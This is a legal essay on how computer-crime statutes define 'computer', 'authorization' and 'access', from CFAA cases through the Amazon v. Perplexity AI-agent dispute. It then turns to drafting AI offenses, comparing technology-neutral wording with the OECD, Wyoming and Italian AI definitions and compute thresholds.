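In 2003 the police, fire and ambulance services of Madison, Wisconsin, shared a Motorola radio system. A computer used one of its 20 frequencies, the control channel, to assign each conversation to an open frequency. On Halloween, with at least 50,000 visitors in the city, a business student named Rajib Mitra blanketed the control channel with a powerful signal, and the emergency services could not coordinate when disturbances broke out. In November he instead added sounds, such as a woman's sexual moan, to the ends of official conversations.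 A jury convicted him on two counts under the damage provision, and he received a 96-month sentence.

In *United States v. Mitra* (2005), Mitra conceded on appeal that he was guilty under the statute's apparent meaning. He argued that Congress could not have intended that meaning because it would make every cell phone, iPod and coffee-shop wireless station a computer. Judge Frank Easterbrook, writing for the Seventh Circuit, agreed that Congress had never contemplated this use of the statute but thought that irrelevant. He reasoned that legislators write general statutes because they know new inventions will come but cannot foresee which ones. He read the exclusions for typewriters and calculators as confirming that the definition covered other devices with processors. He accepted that "the effective scope of the statute grows" as more devices acquire processors, and left it to Congress to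 change that.

Mitra also relied on *Bouie*, the 1964 decision against unforeseeably enlarging criminal statutes. Easterbrook answered that *Bouie* protects people from a surprising reading of a clear statute or an unexpected use of a vague one. The statute in Mitra's case was broad and clear, and the prosecution had applied it as written. For drafters, this means that a general definition can give fair notice of uses that nobody had in mind.

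The Eighth Circuit went further in *United States v. Kramer* (2011). Neil Kramer had pleaded guilty to transporting a minor across state lines for sex, and had used a cell phone to call and text her beforehand. The federal sentencing guidelines increase the sentence when the offender used a computer, as defined in the CFAA. Kramer's phone could do little beyond calls and messages, but the court held that it was a computer because it contained a processor and performed arithmetic and storage functions in ordinary use. The court acknowledged that a basic phone might not fit the everyday meaning of the word. It said that the statutory definition controlled, and that the Sentencing Commission or Congress could narrow the definition if it was too broad.

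Lundberg (2013) notes in *When Is a Phone a Computer?* that the increase in *Kramer* was two levels. The trial judge said that without it he would have imposed 140 months instead of 168. Orin Kerr, a law professor who specializes in computer crime, called the ruling correct in *What is a "Computer"?* (2011). He had pointed out a year earlier that the definition would cover coffeemakers, microwave ovens and children's toys. So the definition lasted because judges were willing to let it cover a very wide range of devices. That breadth did little harm in *Mitra*, where the prosecution also had to prove intentional damage, but in *Kramer* it added more than two years to a man's sentence for ordinary use of a phone.

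### "Without authorization", from *Morris* to *Drew*

The prosecution won the first important case on "authorization." In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year doctoral student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. He wanted to show that network security was weak, but he underestimated how fast the worm would spread, and it crashed or stalled computers at universities, military sites and medical research centers.

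In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit upheld Morris's conviction for releasing a computer worm. The offense at the time required intentional access without authorization to certain computers and a resulting loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that he had legitimate accounts on networked computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, so at most he had exceeded his authorized access, which this provision did not punish. The court disagreed because the worm had entered machines through flaws in an email program and a user-lookup program, and Morris had not used either program for its intended function. The worm also guessed passwords on machines where he had no account. The court added that the trial judge had not needed to define "authorization" for the jury, since the word was in common use and had no technical or ambiguous meaning. It also held that the prosecution had to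 prove that Morris intended the access, but not the damage.

Morris had broken in, so any reasonable meaning of the word covered him. *United States v. Drew* (2009) involved someone who had only broken a website's rules. Lori Drew, a Missouri mother, helped create a MySpace profile for an invented sixteen-year-old boy. The people involved used it to flirt with Megan Meier, a thirteen-year-old who knew Drew's daughter, and then turned on Megan. She killed herself after a message said the world would be a better place without her. Local prosecutors found no state offense that fit. Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles, near MySpace's servers, charged Drew under the CFAA. They argued that MySpace's terms of service required truthful information, and that anyone who breached the terms had no authorization to use the site. The jury rejected the felony charges and convicted her of misdemeanors.

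Judge George Wu set the convictions aside. He accepted that a website's owner can set conditions on access, and that breaching them might make access unauthorized in some sense. But he held that the misdemeanor would be void for vagueness if a conscious breach were enough for a crime. He reasoned that ordinary people expect a breach of contract to lead to a lawsuit at worst, and nothing in the CFAA warned them otherwise. The statute did not specify which terms counted, so the website owner would in effect define the crime and could change the definition at any time. It also gave police and prosecutors no guidelines for choosing whom to pursue among the millions of people who lie about their age or looks online. He did not think the intent requirement solved this problem, because a great many of those people know they are breaking a rule.

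### *Nosal* and *Valle*

The next dispute concerned insiders who use a valid login for something their employer forbids. David Nosal left the executive-search firm Korn/Ferry in 2004 and persuaded former colleagues to help him start a competitor. They used their own credentials to download names and contact details from a confidential database, then sent them to him. Company policy allowed them to use the database but prohibited disclosing its contents. Prosecutors charged Nosal with helping them exceed authorized access with intent to defraud.

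An eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of those charges by nine votes to two in *United States v. Nosal* (2012). Chief Judge Alex Kozinski found two possible readings of "exceeds authorized access". It could describe someone who is allowed to open some files but opens others, or someone who is allowed to open a file but misuses what is in it. The second reading would not have been absurd in Nosal's case, because the charge required fraud. But the same phrase appears in section 1030(a)(2), which does not require fraud, and Kozinski thought it had to mean the same thing in both places. Under the second reading, an employee who played games or read sports pages on an office computer would be a criminal. The government replied that it would not prosecute such minor conduct, but Kozinski did not want people to live "at the mercy of our local prosecutor". He concluded that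 if there was any doubt about what Congress intended, the rule of lenity required the narrower reading.

*United States v. Valle* (2015) was a harder case for judges. Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, had discussed kidnapping, cooking and eating women on a fetish website. He had also used his access to a restricted police database to look up a woman he had known since high school, with no police reason. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap and of exceeding authorized access. The trial judge overturned the conspiracy verdict, finding that the chats were fantasy, and the Second Circuit agreed.

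It then also reversed the computer-crime conviction, by two votes to one. The majority found support for both sides in the text, structure and legislative history. The committee reports compared hacking to trespass, which favored Valle, but did not settle the question. Two plausible readings still remained, so the majority applied lenity. Valle won even though this approach was closer to the stricter of the Supreme Court's two lenity standards than Kozinski's "any doubt" had been.

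Meanwhile, other appeals courts, including the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits, upheld convictions of employees who had misused valid logins. Under the same unchanged statute, a database search could be a federal felony in Georgia but not a federal computer crime in New York.

### *Van Buren*

The conflict reached the Supreme Court in the case of Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant who had asked a local man, Andrew Albo, for a loan. Albo secretly recorded the request and took it to the sheriff's office. The FBI then devised a test in which Albo offered Van Buren about $5,000 to search the state license-plate database, supposedly to learn whether a woman from a strip club was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his own valid credentials, although he had been trained never to use the database for personal purposes. A jury convicted him, and he received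 18 months in prison.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court reversed by a vote of six to three. Everyone agreed that Van Buren had accessed the computer with authorization and had obtained information from it. The question was whether he was "entitled so to obtain" the license-plate record. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion read "so" as referring to the only manner of obtaining information already stated in the definition, which was using a computer that one may access. Under that reading, a person commits an offense by opening a folder they have no access to, but not by opening a folder they may access for a bad reason.

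The government read "so" to cover every circumstance of the search, including its purpose. On that reading, an employee could lawfully open Folder Y in the morning to prepare for a meeting, then commit a crime by opening it in the afternoon to help with a job application to a competitor. Barrett objected that nothing in the text restricted the source of the limits, which could be state statutes, private agreements or anything else. The government complained that on her reading the word added nothing. She answered that without "so", someone who downloaded forbidden personnel files could claim to be entitled to the information because the human resources office would have handed over paper copies. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, relied on "entitled" to reach the government's result, arguing that a person is entitled to something only when the proper grounds are in place.

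Barrett also noted that the 1984 version had expressly covered people who used authorized access for purposes "to which such authorization does not extend". Congress later removed the reference to purpose, and she presumed that it intended the deletion to have an effect. The act's definitions of "damage" and "loss" also supported her reading, since they describe technological harm such as corrupted files, which Van Buren's search had not caused.

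In *Van Buren*, the majority read the CFAA narrowly without relying on lenity. Van Buren had argued that the consequences of the government's reading triggered lenity or constitutional avoidance. The majority said that neither canon was "in play" because text, context and structure already supported him. It called the consequences, which included criminal liability for a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", "extra icing on a cake already frosted". Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, who disagreed about lenity a year later, both joined the opinion. A defendant's lawyer can cite *Van Buren* for a narrow reading of the CFAA, but not for a rule about how to read other statutes.

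The opinion described liability under both halves of section 1030(a)(2) as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry". Either a person can enter a computer or an area within it, or the person cannot, and motive does not matter. The majority left open, in a footnote, whether the gate must be a technical barrier, such as a password, or can also be a limit in a contract or policy. Suppose a firm tells a contractor in writing never to open the payroll folder but forgets to lock it. A contractor who looks may have committed a felony if a written rule counts as a gate, but commits no offense if only a technical barrier does. Aaron's Law, a bill introduced in Congress in 2013, would have limited the offense to getting around technological or physical barriers, but it never passed.

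### Scraping and the 2022 charging policy

The Ninth Circuit applied the gate test to public websites in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ, a data-analysis company, used automated programs to copy public LinkedIn profiles to tell employers which workers might leave. LinkedIn demanded that it stop and put up technical blocks. hiQ obtained a preliminary injunction against the blocking, and the appeals court upheld it. The judges thought that a site open to anyone with a browser probably has no gate, so scraping it is probably not access "without authorization". Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement through scraping and fake profiles, and that the case closed with a $500,000 consent judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

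In May 2022 the Justice Department changed its charging policy. The old version had left prosecution for breaking a website's terms possible, though the Supreme Court had noted its statement that such prosecution "may not be warranted". The new policy told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. It also listed conduct that is not enough for a charge on its own, such as embellishing a dating profile or checking sports scores at work. For charges of exceeding authorized access, it generally required the computer itself to be divided into separate areas, except where a contract or policy barred a person from particular files in all circumstances.

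The policy also answers part of the question in the footnote for people outside an organization. If a computer's owner revokes permission in an unambiguous written message that the recipient understands, prosecutors may treat later access as unauthorized. Much of the statute's practical boundary is therefore now set outside its text, in part by a policy that does not bind courts, creates no rights for defendants, and can be withdrawn by a later attorney general.

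### An AI agent in Amazon's store

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that users can tell to find or buy things on Amazon. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to interact with the store, and Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent. In its November 2025 complaint, Amazon called this trespass and said that trespass with "code rather than a lockpick" was just as unlawful, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). The suit was civil, but the CFAA's civil and criminal provisions use the same words, so a court's reading of "access" in one applies to the other.

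In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, finding that it had probably accessed password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorization. The Ninth Circuit paused the order within days (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and vacated it on August 4.

The appeals court never got as far as authorization. It decided that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers at all. The reasoning depended on how the product works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out in detail:

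- Comet runs on the user's own machine, and the user's browser requests pages from Amazon.
- The Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser shows and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
- Those servers return instructions for navigating the page, which the Assistant then carries out in the browser.

*Van Buren* had described access as entering a system, and Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's, so the court held that the user was the one who entered. The Assistant could not be the offender either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer and the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges cited a definition of "whoever" from the federal firearms laws, although Congress has enacted an almost identical one for the whole U.S. Code.

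The panel used lenity as a supporting argument. Ropes & Gray reports that it worried Amazon's theory could "expose users themselves to criminal liability" for using an AI browser. Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime law also failed. Rijo explains that this law defines access more broadly and reaches anyone who causes unauthorized access, but the panel reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, was still the one causing it.

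The court limited its ruling to these facts, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court did not decide what would happen if a developer had more control over its agent. An agent that runs on the developer's own servers and logs in from there would be a different case. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, expects courts to look closely at what each provider does, and says the line between tool and actor is not yet clear. He also asks where the decision leaves users, since Amazon could in principle bring the same claims against them if they are the ones who accessed Amazon.

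On September 10, the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request for further relief, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. At about the same time, Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, citing its own conditions of use. The suit against Perplexity appears to be still pending as of December 2026. The appeals court's ruling depends heavily on where the traffic ran, so new facts about that could change the outcome.

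The worm in *Morris* was also a program, and it entered thousands of machines without its author touching any of them, yet the Second Circuit readily concluded that Morris had accessed them. The two decisions are consistent if the person who sets a program to work is the one who accesses the computer, meaning the author in *Morris* and the customer in the Comet case. That rule is much harder to apply to an agent that breaks into a system when nobody told it to.

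### The British statute

The British Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act 1990 after the prosecution of Gold and Schifreen failed, and deliberately left "computer" undefined. The Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, had advised this in 1989. It thought that any definition wide enough to be safe would be so complicated that lawyers would argue over it at length, whereas the word's ordinary meaning would cause no serious difficulty.

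The basic offense instead applies to a person who causes a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorized and the person knows it is. The act defines access as unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control that kind of access and does not have consent from someone who is.

The Law Commission's forecast has held up. The best-known judicial description of a computer, Lord Hoffmann's "a device for storing, processing and retrieving information", comes from a 1997 case about evidence from a breath-testing machine, not from a prosecution for hacking. The disputes under the act have been over consent, as in America. In *DPP v Bignell* (1997), two police officers obtained car-registration details from the police computer for private reasons. The court held that this was not unauthorized access, because they had authority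 to get such data, though not for that purpose. *Van Buren*, decided more than twenty years later, raised the same issue on similar facts.

The House of Lords considered the same definition in 1999, when the United States sought the extradition of a man named Allison. An American Express employee in Florida had permission to view the customer accounts assigned to her, but she opened others and passed on details that her associates used to forge cards. A lower court had followed *Bignell* and found that she had authority over data of that kind. The Lords disagreed, holding that authority to view one account does not extend to another. They criticized the reasoning in *Bignell* but left its result largely alone. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), the High Court thought that a company that accepts email does not consent to receiving millions of messages from a former employee who wants to disable its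 server.

### Did "authorization" cause the trouble?

Many drafters would infer from this history that a broad word for the technology is safe and an open-ended word for the wrong is dangerous, and a good deal supports that inference. The defendants won in *Drew*, *Nosal*, *Valle* and *Van Buren*, and none of those decisions depended on whether the machine was a computer. British drafters left "computer" undefined, whereas Congress defined it elaborately. The word caused as little trouble in Britain as in the United States, but British courts still had to resolve disputes about permission.

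But the lack of a harm requirement in some of the provisions could explain these results as well as the word "authorization" does. Morris and Mitra lost under provisions that required damage to a computer, whereas Drew, Valle and Van Buren won under section 1030(a)(2), which requires only that the defendant obtain information. Easterbrook said that people who accidentally erase songs on an iPod are safe because the damage must be intentional and substantial. *Nosal* is the exception, since the charge there required fraud, but the judges were worried about how "exceeds authorized access" would apply in the provision that does not require fraud.

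The breadth of "computer" also contributed to the alarm in *Van Buren*. Section 1030(a)(2) originally protected only certain financial information, so it would not have covered a license-plate search or a dating profile. The justices could say that the government's reading made criminals of millions of people only because the section now covers any information on any connected computer. If it had remained limited to financial information, the ambiguity about purpose would have affected few people outside banking.

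*Amazon v. Perplexity* is a different kind of evidence against the inference, because the case depended on the word "access", which names neither the machine nor the wrong. In 1986 the word hardly seemed to need a definition, since a person sat at a keyboard and the computer on the other end responded. An AI agent divides that act among a user, a browser and a distant server. Words for ordinary actions can become outdated when technology changes who performs them, and a drafter who concentrates on defining "artificial intelligence" may overlook verbs such as "access", "send" and "publish".

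Finally, the evidence on "computer" is thin. It consists mainly of two appeals, one of them about sentencing. One defendant had disabled a city's emergency radios and the other had transported a minor for sex, and judges rarely go out of their way to help such defendants. Nobody has yet gone to prison for tampering with a household device such as a coffeemaker, and a court faced with that case might find the definition less clear than Easterbrook did.

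A narrower point survives these objections. "Without authorization" worked well when the defendant had no permission of any kind. It covered Morris's worm, which nobody in Congress had imagined. It also covered Nosal in the end. The Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction on other counts in 2016 because his group had used a remaining employee's password after the firm revoked their own logins. The trouble came when prosecutors used the phrase to enforce rules that private parties had written for their own purposes. Barrett made a version of this point in *Van Buren*. On the government's reading, police officers would risk prison if their department forbade *using a database* for private purposes, but not if it forbade *using the information* in it, although a department might have seen little difference between the two rules.

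AI companies publish usage policies that are longer than MySpace's terms were, and they revise them often. A crime of "using an AI system in a manner its provider has not authorized" would repeat the theory that failed in *Drew* and let the provider decide what is criminal. Most of the conduct such a crime would target can be described directly. Congress could have covered Van Buren's conduct with an offense of selling information from a police database, without exposing people who read the news on a work computer to prosecution.

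## Naming the technology or leaving it out

Congress named the technology in its computer-crime statute, but the name caused few of the statute's problems. Drafters of an AI harm offense must first decide whether to mention artificial intelligence at all. A technology-neutral statute, such as a ban on extortion, describes the act or harm without tying it to a particular technical means. A technology-specific statute, such as a ban on extortion with an AI-cloned voice, names the means or defines it technically.

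*Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) treats naming the technology and leaving it out as two ends of a scale. A city could forbid people to use AK-47s in a park, or guns, or weapons, or to do anything that might hurt others. Each broader rule covers more future devices but leaves visitors less sure of what they may do. For example, they may not know whether the broadest rule forbids a Frisbee, which is probably not a weapon but might hurt someone.

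Drafters deciding how specifically to name a technology can compare wordings by how much notice they give people of what is forbidden, how well they cover means invented later, how much innocent conduct they catch, and how easily someone can design a product around them. Technology-neutral wording can still be precise. Law professors Crootof and Ard point out that a nighttime noise limit of 50 decibels is more exact than a duty to use leaf blowers courteously, even though the limit names no machine.

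### An airplane, a bump stock and a gun kit

In 1919 Congress made it a crime to move a stolen motor vehicle across state lines. The definition listed automobiles, trucks and motorcycles, and ended with "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". William McBoyle moved a stolen airplane from Illinois to Oklahoma, and a jury convicted him.

The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted that "vehicle" could be stretched to cover something that flies, but said that in everyday speech the word brings to mind something that moves on land. He thought people deserved a warning "in language that the common world will understand". Airplanes were well known when Congress passed the law in 1919, but Congress did not mention them. Lawyers still puzzle over the word. The Congressional Research Service (2018)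 uses an imaginary ban on vehicles in a park to show how hard it is to tell whether such a law covers bicycles, golf carts or drones.

Congress fixed the problem both by leaving the technology out and by naming it. In 1934 it criminalized moving stolen goods worth $5,000 or more across state lines, whatever the goods were. In 1945 it added aircraft to the vehicle statute. The 1934 wording would also cover a stolen drone or rack of AI chips worth that much.

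Two recent gun cases show that a technical definition can fail or hold depending on which feature it describes. Since 1934, federal law has defined a machine gun as a weapon that automatically shoots more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock replaces the stock of a semiautomatic rifle and lets the gun slide back and forth. The shooter holds the trigger finger still and pushes the barrel forward with the other hand, and the recoil makes the trigger strike the finger hundreds of times a minute. In 2017, a gunman used bump stocks to kill dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert. The federal firearms agency, which had earlier told makers that many of these devices were legal, then reclassified them as machine guns.

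In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Court rejected that reading by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that the trigger resets between shots, so each shot requires a separate function of the trigger, however fast the gun fires. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, thought that a "function of the trigger" meant the shooter's single act of starting the firing, and that the majority's reading would help manufacturers get around the law. Justice Samuel Alito joined the majority but had little doubt that the Congress that enacted the definition would have seen no material difference between the two weapons. He said Congress could amend the statute.

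Nine months later, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Court upheld a rule that treated some home-assembly gun kits as firearms. The Gun Control Act of 1968 defines a firearm as a weapon that will expel a projectile by the action of an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. A first-time buyer had put together one popular kit in 21 minutes. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for seven justices, reasoned that people often call an unfinished product by the finished product's name when its purpose is plain, as when someone calls a box of unassembled parts a table. The plaintiffs had challenged the rule on its face, so the Court needed to find only that some kits qualified. It did not decide how incomplete a kit must be to fall outside the law.

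The machine-gun definition depends on what happens inside the weapon, while the firearm definition depends mostly on what the weapon does. An inventor can change a weapon's mechanism more easily than its function. In an AI offense, "a neural network trained on voice recordings" would resemble the machine-gun definition, and "a realistic imitation of a real person's voice" would resemble the firearm definition. But functional wording can also contain a technical limit. The 1968 firearm definition requires an explosive, so it excludes air rifles and would exclude a gun that fired bullets with magnets.

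### How judges treat old words and new machines

Judges who approve of updating a statute can do so by looking to its purpose. In 1935, when horses pulled mowers, Wisconsin protected a farmer's "one mower" from creditors. Fifty years later a bankrupt farmer wanted to keep a haybine, a much larger machine pulled by a tractor. Judge Frank Easterbrook, who later wrote *Mitra*, allowed it, reasoning that the law existed to leave farmers a minimal set of equipment.

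Finnegan (2024) proposes turning this instinct into a rule in *The Technology Canon*. If a technology fairly falls within a statute's words but differs materially from what existed at enactment, judges should read the statute in light of the "mischief", the problem that prompted it. Finnegan distinguishes the mischief from the legislators' intentions because outside evidence can establish the mischief. A judge could consult findings written into the statute, news coverage, or reports by independent research bodies.

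Interpreting a statute by the problem it was meant to address is an old idea, and it can narrow a statute as well as extend it. Bray (2021), in *The Mischief Rule*, recounts a 1902 Tennessee case about a law on animals on railroad tracks. The judges held that three domesticated geese were not "animals" under the law because the problem behind it was derailments. They reasoned that otherwise trains would have to stop for frogs and fishing worms.

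In criminal law the canon could hurt defendants. Finnegan finds that when Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, nearly all experts thought the main threat came from insiders who misused their access. That finding favors the dissenters in *Van Buren*, who would have upheld the conviction. The canon also cannot make up for a badly chosen term, because it applies only where the words fairly fit. The bump stock was new, and rapid fire was certainly the mischief, but six justices thought the words did not fit.

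By contrast, *Major Technological Questions*, an article in the *George Washington Law Review*, argues that courts should doubt whether old, generally worded statutes settle major questions about new technologies, including AI. Judges who took that view would apply a technology-neutral statute less broadly than its words allow. A legislature can guard against this by stating that the offense covers later inventions. American copyright law does so for copying "by any method now known or later developed", a phrase that Crootof and Ard give as a model of neutral drafting.

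### Can drafting keep a law current?

The best-known defense of specific statutes comes from Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown. In a 2010 article on surveillance law, which Crootof and Ard quote, Ohm described an overlooked benefit of specific rules: they "sunset when new technologies are introduced". A law about telephones, for example, does not govern the internet. Legislators who act early know little about a technology, so a rule that lapses when the technology changes limits the damage from their mistakes. An expiration date chosen in advance would be more arbitrary.

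This works less well for crimes, because no one may notice the sunset until a defendant goes free, as happened with Gold and Schifreen, the Prestel hackers.

Ohm (2025), in *Focusing Privacy Law*, defends narrow statutes on other grounds, arguing that they make Congress define the rules itself, let states experiment, and probably attract less lobbying than a single comprehensive law. But the statutes Ohm favors are limited to a particular use or kind of information. Illinois's law on fingerprints and faceprints, for example, applies to whoever handles them. For AI crimes, this argument supports an offense limited to voice-cloning extortion better than one limited to a type of model.

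Crootof and Ard see merit in both technology-specific and technology-neutral laws. They note that criminal law especially needs clarity, because of lenity, and that specific laws provide it. Specific laws also keep decisions with the legislature, whereas neutral ones pass them to prosecutors and judges. But specific laws leave gaps and encourage people to change their conduct just enough to avoid them. Neutral laws grow too broad as technology changes, and an overly broad law can discourage legislators from passing a better one because the subject looks settled. On cybercrime, Do and Selvadurai (2025), in *Future Crime*, are more critical of specific wording, arguing that it shortens the life of existing statutes.

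Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian law professor, doubts that wording can solve the problem, whether a rule names the technology or leaves it out. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) begins with a rule that all cars must have anti-lock brakes. A neutral version would require any car to stop within a certain distance on a wet road. But a new kind of car that bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit could break the neutral rule while still serving its purpose. The drafter could instead ban harmful collisions, or go further and require everyone to act to preserve human life, but a rule that general would give a car maker no practical guidance.

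She advises drafters to write for the most general goal at which the rule still works in practice, and to replace shorthand, for instance by writing "preserved communication" where "document" is only a convenient label for one. She expects agencies and courts to do the rest. A criminal statute has to be more specific than a car-safety rule, because the vagueness doctrine forbids the most general wording and judges have less freedom to adapt narrower wording. Whether an agency may adjust the definition of a crime concerns how to keep an offense current after enactment.

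Better wording also cures only some kinds of aging. Salvador (2026), in *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change*, reviewed 62 works and found that rules become obsolete in four ways, which can overlap:

- People stop obeying the rule, or enforcing it becomes too hard. Cheap copying over the internet did this to copyright.
- The rule no longer achieves its aim. American wiretap law protected messages in transit, so a court found no violation when the Secret Service seized a computer and read the emails stored on it.
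- The aim disappears. DNA tests removed the reason for an 1872 California rule that presumed a husband to be the father of his wife's children.
- The rule starts doing harm. Landowners' rights once extended up to the heavens, until airplanes needed the sky.

Broader wording would have prevented the wiretap problem, but it could not have made people obey copyright law. An offense of publishing fake nude pictures faces problems of both coverage and enforcement. Neutral wording can ensure that it covers the next image generator, but the police still have to find whoever posted the picture. New technology can also make an AI offense harmful. A ban on generating a synthetic voice without a label might have looked harmless in 2020, but it would now apply to people whose phones translate their calls in an imitation of their own voice.

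### Defining artificial intelligence

If an offense names artificial intelligence, the prosecution must prove that the system involved meets the definition of that term. The most widely copied definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, which adopted it in 2019 and revised it in 2023. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 closely follows the revised version. Some of the definition's main clauses narrow it much more than others.

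- **"Machine-based system."** This excludes almost nothing. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines would include even a biological system that provides computing capacity.
- **"Varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness."** The EU text requires some independence from human control, which excludes tools that a person operates entirely by hand. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a model that never changes after release still counts.
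- **"For explicit or implicit objectives."** The 2019 version referred to "human-defined" objectives. The revision dropped that phrase, so a developer cannot argue that nobody chose the goal that a system picked up in training.
- **"Infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs."** This clause separates AI from ordinary software. The AI Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.
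- **"Such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions."** "Such as" makes this a list of examples. "Content" was missing in 2019 and arrived only after image generators and chatbots had become popular.

The OECD's definition of AI was about as general as its drafters could make it, but it still needed revision after four years. If a state had copied the 2019 version into a criminal statute, its prosecutors might have had to argue that a fake video was a "prediction".

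The Wyoming Legislature used wording close to the OECD's older version in its 2026 act, but added content such as images, audio and text and replaced "machine-based" with "machine learning-based", which it did not define. Machine learning usually means that a program derives its behavior from data instead of having a programmer write out each rule. That covers today's chatbots and image generators. Read literally, it also covers a spreadsheet that fits a line to past sales to predict next month's, but this breadth rarely matters because the act's offenses require much more than having such a system.

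The act's limit to machine learning matters more. The act makes it a felony to develop or distribute an AI system specifically designed to promote self-harm, intending or knowing that people will use it that way. If a man writes a branching script by hand that encourages teenagers to injure themselves, and puts it online as a chatbot, the harm is the same as if he had trained a model to encourage them. But this offense does not apply to him, because his program learned nothing from data.

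The word "any" in Wyoming's definition could also give defendants an argument. The definition covers a system that can generate outputs "for any given set of objectives", where the OECD's 2019 text had "a given set". The maker of an app that only removes clothes from photographs could argue that the definition excludes the app because it serves a single objective. A judge would probably reject this argument, since it would exclude the products that worried the legislature, but the drafters could have avoided the dispute by keeping "a".

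A 2025 Italian law brings the EU's regulatory definition of an AI system into the criminal code. It punishes anyone who causes unjust harm by spreading, without the consent of the person depicted, deceptive images, videos or voices "falsified or altered" with AI systems. The offense does not cover equally convincing fakes made with manual editing software, and if a file carries no trace of its origin, the defendant can dispute how he made it.

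### Computing power as a definition

Some laws use a number instead of a description. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as potentially posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). California's 2025 law on frontier models uses 10<sup>26</sup>. Neither threshold defines a crime, but a drafter might borrow one for an offense of releasing a dangerous model.

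A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. Training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a piece of text, often part of a word). DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>

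That is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Outside researchers estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. GPT-4 was therefore above the EU threshold, while a newer model that beat it on most tests was well below.

A threshold based on training compute gives developers clear notice but gives users none, because they cannot tell from a chat window how much computing went into a model. Better training methods let dangerous models fall below the threshold, and cheaper chips push harmless ones above it. Firms can also easily avoid it by stopping training just short of the number or by using a large model's answers to train a small one. The threshold can still help decide which companies owe special duties, but as an element of a crime about harm, it would lead to acquittals for reasons unrelated to what the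 defendants did.

The table applies each test to six systems. The last is already plausible, since AI models now write large amounts of ordinary software.

| System | OECD and EU definition | Wyoming's definition | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading commercial chatbot | In | In | Usually in |
| DeepSeek-V3 | In | In | Out |
| A spam filter trained on examples | In | In | Out |
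| A chatbot following a script written by hand | Out | Out | Out |
| A diagnosis program that reasons from rules supplied by doctors | In, on the Commission's reading | Out | Out |
| An ordinary program that an AI model wrote without human help | Unclear | Probably out | Out |

### Lists with a catch-all

Many drafters list known technologies and add a catch-all clause, such as "or any other technological means". The list gives notice, and the clause is meant to cover future technologies. American courts tend to read the clause narrowly, using two rules of interpretation. Under *noscitur a sociis*, a word takes meaning from the words around it. Under *ejusdem generis*, a general phrase after a list covers only things of the same kind as those listed. Finnegan cites a survey in which 71 percent of the congressional staff members questioned said that terms in a statutory list always or often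 relate to one another.

*Yates v. United States* (2015) concerned the catch-all phrase "tangible object". Prosecutors accused John Yates, a commercial fisherman in Florida, of having his crew throw undersized red grouper overboard after an officer told him to keep them as evidence. They charged him under a law, passed after the Enron scandal, that forbids destroying "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct an investigation. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for four justices, limited the phrase to objects used to record or preserve information, such as a hard drive, which excluded fish. Justice Alito supplied the fifth vote on narrower grounds. Justice Elena Kagan's dissent relied on the ordinary meaning of the words, which includes fish.

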